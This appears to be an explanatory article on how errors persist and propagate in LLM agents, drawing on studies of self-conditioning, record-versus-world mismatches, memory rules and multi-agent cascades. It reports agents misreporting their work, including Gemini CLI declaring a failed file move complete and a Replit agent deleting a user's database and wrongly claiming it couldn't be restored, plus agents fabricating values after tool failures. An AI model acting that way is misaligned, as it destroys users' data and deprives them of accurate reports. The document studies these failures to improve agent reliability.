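A clearer error message should help if the models didn't understand the original one, but it would hardly matter if they were copying text from their context. Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that the system had recorded the call, and 83% of the increase remained. Most of the harm therefore came from the presence of the call's exact wording. More detailed error messages made no measurable difference, but messages that quoted the failed call made a repeat more likely.

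A second identical failure typically raised the probability that the model would make the exact same call again by a factor of about 28, and a third roughly doubled that probability. An agent that has failed twice with the same call is therefore more likely to repeat it than one that has failed once, even though it has seen more evidence that the call doesn't work.

Gumaan then let one of the models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, carry out 24 tasks by itself and varied what happened to failed calls. The table gives the percentage of tasks that succeeded and the percentage of failed calls that exactly repeated an earlier failed call.

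| Treatment of failed calls | Tasks solved | Repeated failures |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the call and the error message | 42 | 31 |
| Also tell the model not to repeat failed calls | 58 | 24 |
| Delete the failed step | 33 | 80 |
| Replace the call with a short description of the error | 33 | 16 |
| Keep the call but block the model from writing it again | 42 | 8 |
| Use the description and the block together | 33 | 7 |

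Deleting the failed step caused the most repetition. It restored the exact context that had produced the wrong call, and because the model always generated its most likely output, it produced the same call again. Random sampling would reduce this problem.

In ALFWorld, by contrast, deleting failures helped, possibly because Wang and colleagues deleted them from the middle of a run, where later steps could remain in the history. The context then differed both from the one that led to the failure and from the one that contained it. Gumaan similarly concludes that the context has to change after a failure, but not by adding the failed call.

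The block cut repeated failures from 31% to 8%, but the share of tasks solved stayed at 42%. The model was so small that it still made other errors, such as writing prose where the system expected a call. The instruction not to repeat calls did raise success, but the drop in repetition was small enough to be due to chance, and the instruction had no measurable effect in the more precise test of probabilities. The instruction may have made the model more careful in some other way.

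Within each family of models, the larger one had a weaker tendency to repeat failed calls. A line fitted through all six models would reach zero tendency at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time moves that point to between 20 and 79 billion. Gumaan rejects the line as a forecast, so the experiment doesn't show how strongly today's much larger models repeat failed calls.

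### A wrong count that nobody corrects

Self-conditioning makes new errors more likely. An error can also do lasting harm without causing new ones if the model carries it forward. In the two-state model, self-conditioning raises the chance of going off course, while a carried error keeps the recovery rate low.

In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning turned off, a ledger of 400 records. For each record, the model had to write a running count, add two numbers and copy some text, or report that it had seen the record before. The count was easy, since the model only had to add one to the number on its previous line. It made no counting errors across 20 runs, a total of 8,000 steps.

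Serval then changed a single line of the history, making the count ten too high. In all 20 runs, the model's count was still ten too high 16 to 20 steps later. Each of those steps would be correct by the running-sum study's measure, because the model added one every time, but the recovery rate was zero. This is partly because the model was instructed to carry the number forward and had no reason to count the records again.

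When a message with the true count came before every later record, all 20 runs returned to the correct value within two steps. In another test, Serval produced errors by inserting irrelevant text before every record, which made the count go wrong in 15 of 20 runs within 200 steps. No run went wrong with a reminder at every step, but 19 did with neutral text of the same length. A single reminder after the first error was less reliable. Of the 15 affected runs, five never returned to the true count, four recovered but later went wrong again, and four recovered and stayed correct to the end. One other run recovered only briefly, and the last went wrong too late to judge.

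Relevant text could also disrupt the count. A list of the codes the model had already seen helped it recognise repeated records, at least in some comparisons, but made the count fail in all 20 runs. Designers who add helpful information to an agent's context therefore need to check that it doesn't disrupt something else the agent is tracking.

The reminders came from a program that had the right answer. Where such a program exists, it could often keep the count instead of the agent. For values recorded only by the agent, a reminder copied from that record would repeat any error in it.

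### Whether reasoning protects agents

The running-sum experiment gives a clear result for one kind of task, but that result may not hold for agents. In the experiment, the words and the dictionary stay in the prompt, so a reasoning model can recompute the sum without relying on its earlier answers. An agent that has moved objects around a house often has only its own transcript as a record of where it put them. If an agent also keeps its earlier reasoning in context, it loses the fresh start that may have protected the Qwen3 models.

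Agents' failures often resemble self-conditioning. Sinha and colleagues read another group's notes on failed runs and looked for agents that repeated earlier mistakes or misjudged their progress because of their own earlier output. They found this in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, a test for general assistants, 33% on the shopping task WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld. These figures rest on judgements of failed runs only, with no comparison runs in which the earlier mistakes were absent.

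None of these studies tested the most important case, which is a current frontier agent with failures planted in its transcript. The evidence that reasoning removes the effect comes from one family of models adding numbers, and the evidence of harm in agents comes from models that were very small or had little room to reason. A test of the missing case would continue the same run from the same state with and without the planted failures, first with reasoning and then without, and would vary whether the agent keeps its old reasoning.

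Reasoning might help because it prompts a model to use an ability it already has. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (Petrova and Vejsiu, 2026) discusses earlier findings that models reliably correct an error when it seems to come from somebody else but miss the same error in their own output. Adding the word "Wait" after the output reduced this blind spot by 89.3%. Similarly, the image-reading models could recognise a bad crop when asked but often didn't act on it unprompted. If the ability is there, a short prompt to reconsider could raise the recovery rate. The failure of the checking prompts in the running-sum task shows that this works only if the check is easy enough for the model to get right.

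### LeCun's argument and day-long tasks

The formula predicts that success falls quickly as tasks get longer, so the length of the tasks that agents now complete is a good test of how much the formula matters in practice. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled human when the model succeeds at it half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 it had reached up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and was doubling about every 3.6 months.

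The horizons contradict LeCun's conclusion that long tasks need a major redesign, since these models still write one token at a time. They can't refute the formula itself, because a small enough e fits any result. For example, if an agent wrote a million tokens during a 27-hour task and errors were permanent, an even chance of success would require an error rate of about 7 errors per 10 million tokens.

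Better accuracy explains part of the progress. When all the additions in the running-sum task were given in a single turn, Sinha and colleagues found that GPT-5 could do 2,176 of them and get the right total at least 80% of the time. Without correction, this would require an error rate of about one in 10,000 additions. But over the course of a million tokens of programming, an agent more plausibly makes many mistakes and fixes them when a test fails than makes almost none. METR's horizons don't distinguish between making fewer mistakes and fixing them.

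Models do worse on tasks without a clear check, which is consistent with error correction being important. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that when models designed new evaluations for METR, its staff judged none of them useful. An agent writing code can find its mistakes by running tests, but it gets no error message for a poor research idea. However, reinforcement learning is also harder to apply to such tasks, so the models may simply be less skilled at them.

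The horizon figures are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Even the lower figure would be nearly 12 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The time a task takes humans is therefore an uneven measure of how many chances an agent has to go wrong.

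LeCun's argument is stronger when users need near-certainty. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR doesn't report a horizon for 99% success because it would need many more tasks, and very short ones. Under a constant failure rate, a model with a 27-hour horizon at 50% would succeed 99% of the time on tasks of up to 23 minutes. With Ord's value of k = 0.6, which fitted earlier agents better, the limit would be about 84 seconds. Both figures extrapolate far beyond the measurements, but they show that a long 50% horizon guarantees little about reliability on short tasks.

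## A coding agent whose record disagrees with the disk

Failed tests and error messages lead a coding agent to fix its mistakes, but it gets neither when a failed action looks like a success. In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager trying out AI coding tools, was using Gemini CLI, a Google agent that runs commands on the user's computer. He asked it to rename the folder it was working in and move that folder's files into a new one called "anuraag_xyz project".

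Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes the events in the transcript. The agent tried to create the new folder. The command failed, but the agent treated it as a success and issued commands to move the files there. It then listed the old folder, found no files and reported that this stage was complete. When Gupta asked it to undo the move, it looked for the files in a folder that had never existed.

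### How moving three files can destroy two

On Windows, the same command moves and renames files. If the destination is an existing folder, the file goes into it. If nothing by that name exists, the command renames the file to that name. O'Reilly's *move* lists this as a normal option when moving one file. Suppose a folder contains a.txt, b.txt and c.txt, and an agent tries to move them one at a time into a folder called "project" that doesn't exist.

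| Command | Result | Left in the old folder |
|---|---|---|
| Move a.txt to "project" | a.txt becomes a file named "project" | b.txt, c.txt |
| Move b.txt to "project" | b.txt takes that name and replaces a.txt | c.txt |
| Move c.txt to "project" | c.txt takes that name and replaces b.txt | nothing |

"project" is now a single file with the contents of c.txt, and the other two files are gone. With 100 files, the agent would destroy 99. Listing the destination would reveal the loss, but listing the old folder wouldn't, because it is empty, just as it would be after a successful move.

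The failed folder creation did no damage by itself, but it made the later moves destructive. Those moves would have been correct if the folder had existed. The empty old folder then looked like confirmation that they had worked, which made recovery less likely.

JP Software, which makes a replacement for the Windows command prompt, warns of the same problem in its manual. It recommends ending the destination with a backslash, so that the command reports an error if the folder doesn't exist. PowerShell, another Windows command line, limits the damage by default. According to Microsoft's *Move-Item* documentation, the command gives the first file the missing folder's name, then reports that a file with that name already exists.

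### How much of the story is certain

The overwriting explanation comes from Gupta, and WinBuzzer's *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025) repeats it. Gupta said he knew almost nothing about how the Windows tool works and wrote the analysis with help from AI. His disclaimer still appears in a Hacker News thread reproduced by frontpage. ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident* notes that he has since deleted a post about the incident.

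The evidence that the folder creation failed is also weak. Gupta couldn't find the folder, and Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files* quotes the agent's own explanation that the command "likely failed silently". The agent produced that explanation afterwards from the same transcript, so it isn't independent evidence. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* treats the deletion as Gupta's report rather than as an established fact.

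Some commenters in the thread objected that such a move would only produce an error. They are probably right if a single command uses a wildcard to move several files to a missing folder. One commenter wrote that Windows then refuses to move multiple files to a single file. According to its manual, JP Software's version of the command also gives an error when one command moves several files, while separate moves overwrite one another. Accounts of the incident conflict on which form the agent used. Vanlightly describes a move command for each file, but the thread quotes Gupta's analysis as describing one wildcard command.

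Microsoft states that the command asks for confirmation before overwriting a file unless it runs from a batch script, and one commenter suggested that the agent may have run its commands that way. Another commenter noted that the last file should have survived on the desktop under the folder's name, but found no such file in the command output.

An error message alone can't explain the loss, however, because a refused move leaves the files where they were, and the agent found the old folder empty. Gupta's explanation accounts for the empty folder but not for why the file that should have survived is missing, so it is still unclear what destroyed the files. On all of these accounts, the agent never confirmed that the new folder existed before it moved files there.

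### The record and the world

An agent's record is the account of events in its history, which includes the task, the agent's reasoning and actions, and the receipts, or messages, that tools returned. The world is the actual state of the files, database or objects the agent acted on. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) points out that nothing guarantees the record matches the world. In the three-file example, the record contains a new folder and three successful moves, but the world contains one misnamed file.

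The experiments on self-conditioning changed a model's history in a task that had no world outside that history. Pakhomov and colleagues froze agents mid-task, edited either the record or the world without changing the other, and let a model continue from that point.

Their first experiment used AgentCE-Bench, in which an agent fills the empty slots of a plan, such as a week of meals, after using tools to find what belongs in each. The researchers took 319 runs by two models and stopped each at the two-thirds point, after the agent had entered a wrong value. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then each had 24 steps to continue from there.

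Suppose Tuesday's dinner should be lentil soup but the agent has entered risotto. The plan contained risotto in all four versions of the experiment, and only the history differed:

- The unedited history showed the agent entering risotto and the tool confirming it.
- The truthful version added a message that risotto was wrong, that the plan still contained it and that soup was correct.
- The neutral version added a message of the same length with no information about the task.
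- The rewritten version showed the agent entering soup and the tool confirming it.

The researchers then checked up to three slots that had been empty or wrong at the freeze. They call the share that ended up correct "recovery." This measures success over the whole continuation, unlike the per-step recovery rate in the two-state model.

| History | Recovery (%) |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 50 |
| Neutral note added | 51 |
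| Truthful note added | 66 |
| Rewritten as correct | 44 |

The truthful note raised recovery by 15 percentage points over the neutral note, while rewriting the history lowered it by 6 points compared with the unedited history. Both models showed this pattern. The truthful note and the rewritten history both contained the right answer, so both should have helped if the models were simply copying answers from their context.

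One explanation is that a model uses its record to work out what is left to do. If the record shows soup in Tuesday's slot, the model has no reason to go back to it. This could explain part of the loss, but recovery also fell at slots not mentioned in the rewriting. Those slots accounted for 4.1 of the 6.4 points lost, and Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation for that part.

In a follow-up, the researchers marked one of two slots as done in the record and corrected one of the two in the world. When both changes were to the same slot, the record was true, and the models did 4.6 points better on slots that neither change touched than when the changes were to different slots. This suggests that a false entry can disrupt work elsewhere in the plan. But the effect came almost entirely from the later of the two slots, and the researchers couldn't finish collecting the data, so this is weaker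 evidence than the main result.

### What a useful correction contains

About three quarters of the truthful note's benefit came from the slot it named. In another set of runs, a note containing only the correct value raised recovery by 11.7 points over the unedited history, compared with 16.5 for the full note. A note that identified the incorrect entry without giving a replacement was not measurably better than a neutral one. A system that only detects errors may therefore help little by adding warnings to the history. It also needs the correct value, or a way to make the agent find it.

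Apparent authorship also complicates the comparison between the note and the rewriting. The note came as a message from the user, whereas the rewritten entry appeared as the agent's own action. Some models have a blind spot for errors in their own output, which could favour the note whatever its content. Pakhomov and colleagues suggest testing a false note and a truthful correction inside the agent's own action, which would separate the effect of truth from that of apparent authorship.

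### True and false receipts

The second experiment also changed the environment itself. AppWorld simulates everyday applications, such as email, with a database behind them, and the agent writes programs to use them. The researchers paused runs on 65 tasks just after an agent first changed the database. They either kept the original success message or replaced it with one saying that the operation had failed and no data had changed. Independently of the message, they set the database to its state before or after that change. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then tried to finish the tasks, with these success rates in per cent:

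| Message in the record | Write missing from the database | Write present |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 28 | 49 |
| Failure | 45 | 38 |

The success message lowered task success from 45% to 28% when the write was missing, and raised it from 38% to 49% when the write was present. The two cases with a true message differed by about 3 points. A truthfully reported failure seems to do little damage here, since the agent can repeat the write.

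After a success message, the models repeated the exact request in 53% of runs when the write was missing but in only 10% when it was present. They must often have noticed the difference, but this didn't prevent the loss.

False failure messages caused a different problem, duplicate writes, which in a payment system could mean paying someone twice. In 40 of the tasks, the original write had added a new row to the database. When that row was present but the message reported failure, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote a second copy in 51% of runs, compared with 4% after a true success message.

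When the write was missing, GPT-5.5 succeeded 67% of the time after a failure message but only 41% after a success message. Repeated requests can't fully explain this gap, because the model repeated them about equally often after either message. Part of the gap may arise because success messages sometimes included an identifier, such as the number of a sent email, and later steps that used it would fail if the email didn't exist.

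The researchers repeated the experiment with six more models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, bringing the total to eight. The benefit of a success message depended on the state of the database in seven models by the usual 95% standard, and in six by the stricter standard the researchers had chosen in advance. GPT-4o mini, which met neither standard, repeated the request in more than half its runs regardless of the message or the database. The larger GPT-4o, from the same generation, showed one of the strongest effects, so a model's age doesn't explain the difference.

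### How far these results reach

Pakhomov and colleagues created most of these mismatches themselves, so the experiments measure the effect of a mismatch, not how common it is. They give one figure for mismatches that arose without intervention: of the 1,074 original AgentCE-Bench runs in which the agent declared the task done, 393 (37%) had a plan containing a wrong value that a tool had confirmed as set. In AppWorld, by contrast, all 72 successful writes in the original runs had actually changed the database.

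In the 393 cases, unlike the Gemini CLI incident, the tools did what the agents asked and the confirmations were accurate, but the agents had asked for the wrong thing. The record was wrong only in showing the slot as finished.

Most of the models in the experiments inherited another model's history. That is realistic for a handover, but an agent continuing its own work might behave differently. The step limit also affected the results on AgentCE-Bench. With the rewritten history, 80% of runs used all 24 steps, compared with 60% with the truthful note, so more steps might have narrowed the gap. But the gap was already 26 points after six steps, when nearly all runs were still going, and it was 22 points at the end.

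In AppWorld, the two messages differed in content as well as accuracy. Only the failure message included an explicit statement that no data had changed, and that statement may have prompted some of the duplicate writes.

The sizes of the effects may not carry over to other tasks either. When the researchers varied the record and the world independently on AgentCE-Bench, the interaction was only 3.9 points, compared with 27 in AppWorld. The same test suggests that the mismatch does not account for all of the harm in some models. When the researchers corrected the plan so that the rewritten history became true, rewriting still lowered GPT-5.5's recovery by 5.5 points and GPT-5.6 Sol's by 7.5, though Claude Sonnet 5 no longer showed a measurable loss.

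### When deleting an error helps

Long tasks often require edits to an agent's history. A program may summarise it to save space, repair it after a failed step, or pass it to another agent. Each time, the program has to decide what to keep about past mistakes. In the Gemini CLI case, a summary such as "created the folder and moved the files" would have passed the mistake on as a fact and removed the command output that might have exposed it. It would have been safer to write that the agent had issued the commands but hadn't confirmed that the folder existed.

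Deleting failed turns helped agents in the household simulation ALFWorld. The deleted actions were invalid, so they had changed nothing in the house, and the shorter history still described it correctly. A wrong entry in a meal plan is different because it stays in the plan after the record of it is deleted from the history, and an agent that doesn't know about the entry won't know to correct it.

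Whether to delete the record of a mistake therefore depends on whether the mistake still affects the world. If it doesn't, deleting the record removes a distraction, although the agent may then repeat the same failed call. If it does, the history should include what is wrong and, where possible, the right value. Where the system allows it, restoring the record and the world together to an earlier point avoids the disagreement.

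The experiments support only part of this advice. Pakhomov and colleagues replaced the wrong entry with a false success and didn't test deleting it. Deletion might do less harm, because the slot would look unfinished and the agent could return to it. They also didn't test any real system for summarising or handing over histories. A developer could use their method to test one by freezing an agent at a chosen point, applying the summary, and measuring whether another agent finishes the task from there.

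### Reading the result back

The simplest safeguard is to follow each write with a separate command that reads the state back from the disk or database. In the three-file example, a check after the attempt to create the folder would show that the folder is missing before any file has moved. A check after the first move would still be in time, since a.txt still exists under the wrong name, but a check after all three moves would find the damage too late. WinBuzzer reports that Gupta's analysis identified the lack of a check after each write as a cause of the incident.

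The agent checked once, but it looked in the old folder. A useful check has to give different results depending on whether the action worked. For a move, that means checking that each file is in the new folder, and ideally that its size or contents haven't changed.

Studies of such checks have had encouraging results. In *Done Is Not Correct* (2026), agents created three-dimensional designs with computer-aided design software. A silent failure meant that an agent declared a valid solid finished, but the design failed at least one test of the task's requirements. Agents that produced a design in one go had 22 silent failures in 156 attempts, while agents that had to measure the design before declaring it finished had 5. Of the designs declared finished, 64% were correct without the measuring requirement and 96% were correct with it. The measuring agents worked in a loop with tools, so the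 comparison doesn't isolate the effect of checking. They also declared only 81% of attempts finished, compared with 98% for the other agents.

*Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) compared runs with and without a check of the final state, in 144 matched pairs. The check reduced incorrect final claims by 0.28 on average (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.38). It made no difference for the GPT model in the study, which was already cautious about claiming success. The check therefore helps most with agents that report success too readily.

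The same check protects against false failures. A tool may carry out an action and then time out before confirming it, so an agent that retries may send the same email twice. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes a small program that first checks whether the intended result already exists and allows a retry only if it doesn't. This would address the duplicate rows in AppWorld. People can also check an agent's claims. ITPro reports that an agent from the company Replit destroyed the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin's data and then told him that the database couldn't be rolled back. He tried it anyway and recovered the data.

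### Making an agent act on the check

Detecting an error doesn't always stop an agent from acting on it. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) studied tool responses that look successful but don't answer the request. When warned about such a response, agents often mentioned the warning and became less confident, but most still based their answer on the response. When a short prompt allowed them to answer that the value couldn't be determined, wrong answers after a warning fell from 70.1% to 18.2%. Only checks enforced by the surrounding software were reliable across models.

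Clear failure signals also reduce fabrication. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents made up a value, or a reason for not giving one, in 10% to 25% of cases after a tool failed, depending on the prompt. Almost all of these fabrications occurred when the agent had to infer the failure, and agents reported it honestly when the tool's response stated it. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), between 6% and 26% of runs with faulty tools ended in a confident fabrication. The agents had usually accepted the bad data when they first received it, before any retry, so a check at the end of the task would come after many decisions based on that data.

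Some actions need to be checked before they run, because reading the result back can't undo them. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested a program that checks shell commands before they run. It caught 95.8% of invalid commands but flagged 10.0% of valid ones. The move in the three-file example might still have passed, since the command is valid and only the folder is missing. To catch it, a check would have to confirm that the destination folder exists, or add the backslash that makes Windows confirm it.

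In the 393 AgentCE-Bench runs with a wrong value in the plan, rereading the plan wouldn't have revealed the mistake, because the plan contained the value the agent had meant to enter. The agent would have had to look up again what belonged in the slot, as the design agents did when they measured a part against its specification.

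## False entries in an agent's notes, memories and messages

An agent that works for days produces far more text than it can usefully keep in its context. Its software therefore deletes old steps and keeps shorter notes, such as a summary of events, a list of current goals or lessons for later tasks. Any mistakes in these notes remain after the original steps are deleted.

### An item from another game

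In spring 2025 an independent developer, Joel Zhang, livestreamed Google's model Gemini 2.5 Pro playing the Game Boy game *Pokémon Blue*. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the model, a summary replaced the model's recent actions after every 100 turns, and the software compressed the summaries again after every 1,000. The model also kept a list of goals and contingency plans. Every 25 turns, a second instance of Gemini read the same context and tried to point out mistakes. The model could accept more than a million tokens, but well above 100,000 it tended to repeat old actions instead of making new plans. This informal observation suggests a reason to shorten a history even when it fits in the model's context.

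In one part of the game, a thirsty guard blocks the road until the player brings him a drink from a vending machine. In the remakes, *FireRed* and *LeafGreen*, he wants a special item called Tea, which doesn't exist in the original. Gemini had apparently learned the remakes' version in training. Several times it concluded that it needed the Tea, and it spent many hours looking for it or trying to give it to the guard. Failing to find the Tea did little to correct the mistake, because even a real item could have been somewhere Gemini hadn't looked yet.

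In the worst cases, which Google's report calls context poisoning, false information about the game gets into many parts of the context, including the goals and summaries. The model then pursues impossible or irrelevant goals and keeps repeating the same false statement. In one example, it planned to walk into a house and out again in the hope that a guard would move.

A false entry can take much longer to undo when it has been copied to several places. Suppose it is in the goal list, the summary and the critic's comments, and each review independently has a 50% chance of correcting each copy. If any surviving copy restores the others, a review removes the error only when it corrects all three, which has a probability of one in eight. The error then lasts eight reviews on average, compared with two for a single copy.

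The second instance of Gemini didn't reliably prevent this, and *Gemini 2.5* names that instance as one source of the fixations. It read the same false entries and, being the same model, probably had the same mistaken information about the game. The map was less likely to contain false entries because a program filled it in from the game's memory as the player explored.

The first full run took 813 hours and the second 406.5. For the second, the prompt told the model to play as a newcomer and disregard what it knew about the game. This seems to have prevented several such mistakes, though it may also have kept the model from using correct knowledge. The halved time doesn't measure the effect of the prompt, because the second run also used a newer version of the model and started with the finished supporting software. Zhang had changed that software throughout the first run, for instance adding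 a tool for boulder puzzles when progress slowed.

Later systems have been faster. Downing (2026) reports in *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* that Jev, which isn't a language model, finished the companion game in under a week by choosing from lists of options. Claude Opus 5 coached it when it got stuck. Finishing times don't show how often false notes delayed a system, but outside coaching is one way to recover from such notes. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs of a board game.

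### Rules that come back after deletion

Some agents store experience from finished tasks and retrieve it for similar ones. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of stored experience: records of what the agent did and how the task ended, and rules that a model infers from those records.

Suppose a household agent adopts a rule to search the drawers before going to the microwave. The detour wastes steps, but the agent often finishes anyway. When it later looks for a pattern in its successful runs, it finds that they all begin with the drawers and infers the same rule again. Deleting the rule doesn't help for long, because the old runs still contain the detour. Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction. A recommender has a similar problem when it learns from clicks on items it chose itself.

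They break the risk down into three probabilities: that a new rule draws on runs made under a faulty one, that the new rule is then faulty too, and that the system stores it. With made-up values of 50%, 40% and 50%, one in ten attempts to write a rule would store a faulty rule derived from an earlier one. Designers can intervene at any of the three points.

Their own method, Anti-Persistence, keeps the records and outcomes of runs but never stores rules. For each new task, it retrieves a few similar runs and either shows them to the agent directly or has a model write guidance from them, which may be actions to imitate, an overall strategy or mistakes to avoid. The system usually chooses the option that has worked best on similar tasks, with a bonus for options it has rarely tried. It discards the guidance when the task ends.

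Wang and colleagues tested three open models on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science. After ten rounds of 50 practice tasks each, they froze the memory and gave the agents new tasks. The table shows success rates averaged over the nine combinations of model and test.

| What the agent kept | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6 |
| Rules | 49.0 |
| Records and rules | 49.3 |
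| Records | 53.5 |
| Records, with temporary guidance | 59.9 |

The paper's title is too strong for these averages, since agents did better with every kind of memory than with none. But agents that kept both rules and records did worse than agents that kept only records.

In a more direct test, the agents used guidance written for the current task, which the system then either discarded or stored for later. Storing it lowered success rates in all four comparisons, by 3.3 to 28.0 percentage points. The largest drop was for Llama-4-Scout on ALFWorld, from 54.7% to 26.7%, slightly below the 29.3% it achieved with no memory.

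This is good evidence against storing such guidance, but it doesn't show that errors reproduced themselves. A rule that suited one task may not suit the next. The evidence for reproduction is a correlation. The researchers flagged a rule as harmful if success was at least five points lower on tasks where the agent retrieved it. In most of the six settings, rules descended from a flagged rule were more likely to be flagged themselves, by as much as 55 points. An agent that retrieves certain rules mainly for hard tasks would produce the same pattern, and Wang and colleagues don't treat the link as causal. A stronger test would be to plant a faulty rule, let the agent work under it, delete it, and check whether it reappears in the next set of rules.

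In a separate test on 30 AppWorld tasks, the researchers planted rules to measure only their immediate effect. Success was 23% without rules, 40% with correct ones and 20% with faulty ones, which means the agent completed five more tasks with correct rules and about one fewer with faulty rules. In another test, on WebShop, GPT-5.5 screened each rule before the system stored it. Screening raised the success of an agent that relied on stored rules from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding the screened rules to Anti-Persistence lowered its success from 56.0% to 44.0%, so rules that pass screening can still do harm.

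### Lessons that stay learned

Permanent lessons worked much better in Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues' *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026). In their method, Self-Direction, a model that has failed a task reviews what it did and writes up to 24 short examples of what to do instead. It then uses them to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights about 0.02% of the model's size, while the original weights stay the same. When the agent later fails a task with a similar description, the system loads the matching adapter and tries again.

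To test whether repairs last, the researchers took 185 tasks that an agent built on Qwen3.6-27B had failed and ran the agent on each one three more times. Self-Direction and plain retrying were both allowed up to two attempts each time. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Past mistakes solved | Plain retrying | Self-Direction |
|---|---|---|
| At the first encounter | 42 | 52 |
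| At the first and second | 22 | 40 |
| At all three | 18 | 35 |

With Self-Direction, 76.9% of the repaired mistakes stayed repaired at the second encounter, compared with 52.4% for plain retrying. Many of the fixes from retrying were probably lucky. But these percentages exclude mistakes the agent never repaired. Of all 185 past mistakes, Self-Direction solved only 21.6% at both of the first two encounters, compared with 11.9% for retrying. The advantage also varied and was small on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, where seven repairs lasted through all three encounters with Self-Direction and six with plain retrying.

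Both systems store conclusions that a model drew from its own runs, and one likely reason their results differ is that they use those conclusions at different times. In Wang and colleagues' system, a stored rule enters the context at the start of a task, where it can cause an attempt to fail that would have succeeded. In Self-Direction, the unchanged model always tries first. If the system correctly recognises failure, a bad lesson can waste a retry but can't turn a success into a failure. Earlier lessons also don't influence these first attempts, so new lessons drawn from the attempts are less likely to inherit old errors.

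A lesson also has to fit the task. Kansal and colleagues found that loading an adapter meant for a different task made the agent worse than the unchanged model. The Tea entry also didn't fit its task, though it would have been good advice in *FireRed*. An agent has some chance of noticing such a mismatch only if the note says where the lesson came from and when it applies. Well-matched lessons can transfer to harder tasks. Adapters trained on easy questions from GAIA raised success on 86 harder ones from 40.7% to 51.2%, while two attempts without an adapter reached 43%.

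The protection depends on knowing that an attempt failed. The benchmarks supply that information, but in ordinary use it must come from a user, an external check or the agent itself. If an agent wrongly reports success, it learns no lesson from the run, and a memory that keeps successful runs as examples may store the mistake as something to imitate.

The two studies also tested agents on different kinds of tasks, so the sizes of their effects aren't comparable. Wang and colleagues used new tasks, whereas the 76.9% comes from tasks the agent had already failed, where a stored lesson is most likely to fit.

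### One claim that looks like agreement

When several agents work together, one agent's messages become part of the others' context. Suppose an agent misreads a contract and writes that it ends in March, and two other agents use that date in their work. When the first agent reads their messages, the other two seem to agree with it, although they got the date from its message.

If a claim starts at even odds and three independent sources, each right 80% of the time, support it, the odds in its favour rise to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1. If two of the sources copied the third, the odds are only 4 to 1. An agent that can't tell repetition from independent agreement will be far too confident in repeated claims. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) says this problem gets worse when agents store unverified claims and reuse them. *Collective Hallucination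 in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) also models agents becoming more confident in claims through repeated exposure.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, describe the spread of a single false claim with an equation from the study of epidemics. Let s_i(t) be the probability that agent i relies on the claim in round t. Then

s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ) · s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) · [1 − Π(1 − β · s_j(t))].

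The product runs over the agents j whose messages agent i reads, β is the chance that one such message passes the claim on, and δ is the chance per round that an agent drops it. This is the two-state model again, with δ as the recovery rate, except that an agent's chance of adopting the claim depends on how many of the agents it reads already hold it. With β = 0.37, an agent that reads three messages containing the claim adopts it 1 − 0.63³ = 75% of the time.

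While few agents hold the claim, their number changes by a factor of about 1 − δ + βρ per round, where ρ, the spectral radius of the network, measures how strongly messages circulate in it. The claim spreads if βρ is greater than δ. Xie and colleagues fitted the model to five agents that all read one another, for which ρ is 4, and got β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025. With these values, the number of agents holding the claim initially grows by a factor of about 2.5 per round. The low recovery rate, δ, isn't surprising, because the researchers had planted a meaningless codeword rather than a real claim, and the agents had no reason to reject it.

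The criterion also misses errors that spread without a loop. If five agents pass messages only forward, from the first to the last, nothing circulates, so ρ is zero and the criterion predicts no growth. Yet in the experiment with that arrangement, 92% of the agents had the codeword after five rounds.

### Three weaknesses in groups of agents

Xie and colleagues then planted a more realistic error, an outdated notice about a data source, in the first agent's instructions and tested it in six common frameworks for building groups of agents. In five of them, every agent ended up relying on the notice, and in the sixth 89% did. The researchers call this spread cascade amplification. It occurred even though several of the groups included a reviewer. But agents are supposed to follow their instructions, so the test measures how far a trusted error spreads rather than how often agents accept false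 statements in general.

The spread also depends on where the error starts, a weakness they call topological fragility. In two frameworks, a central agent assigns work to the others and collects their results. An error that began with the central agent reached every agent, while one that began with a worker reached 15.9% of them in one framework and 9.7% in the other. Checking the central agent's messages should therefore prevent more damage than checking the same number of messages from workers.

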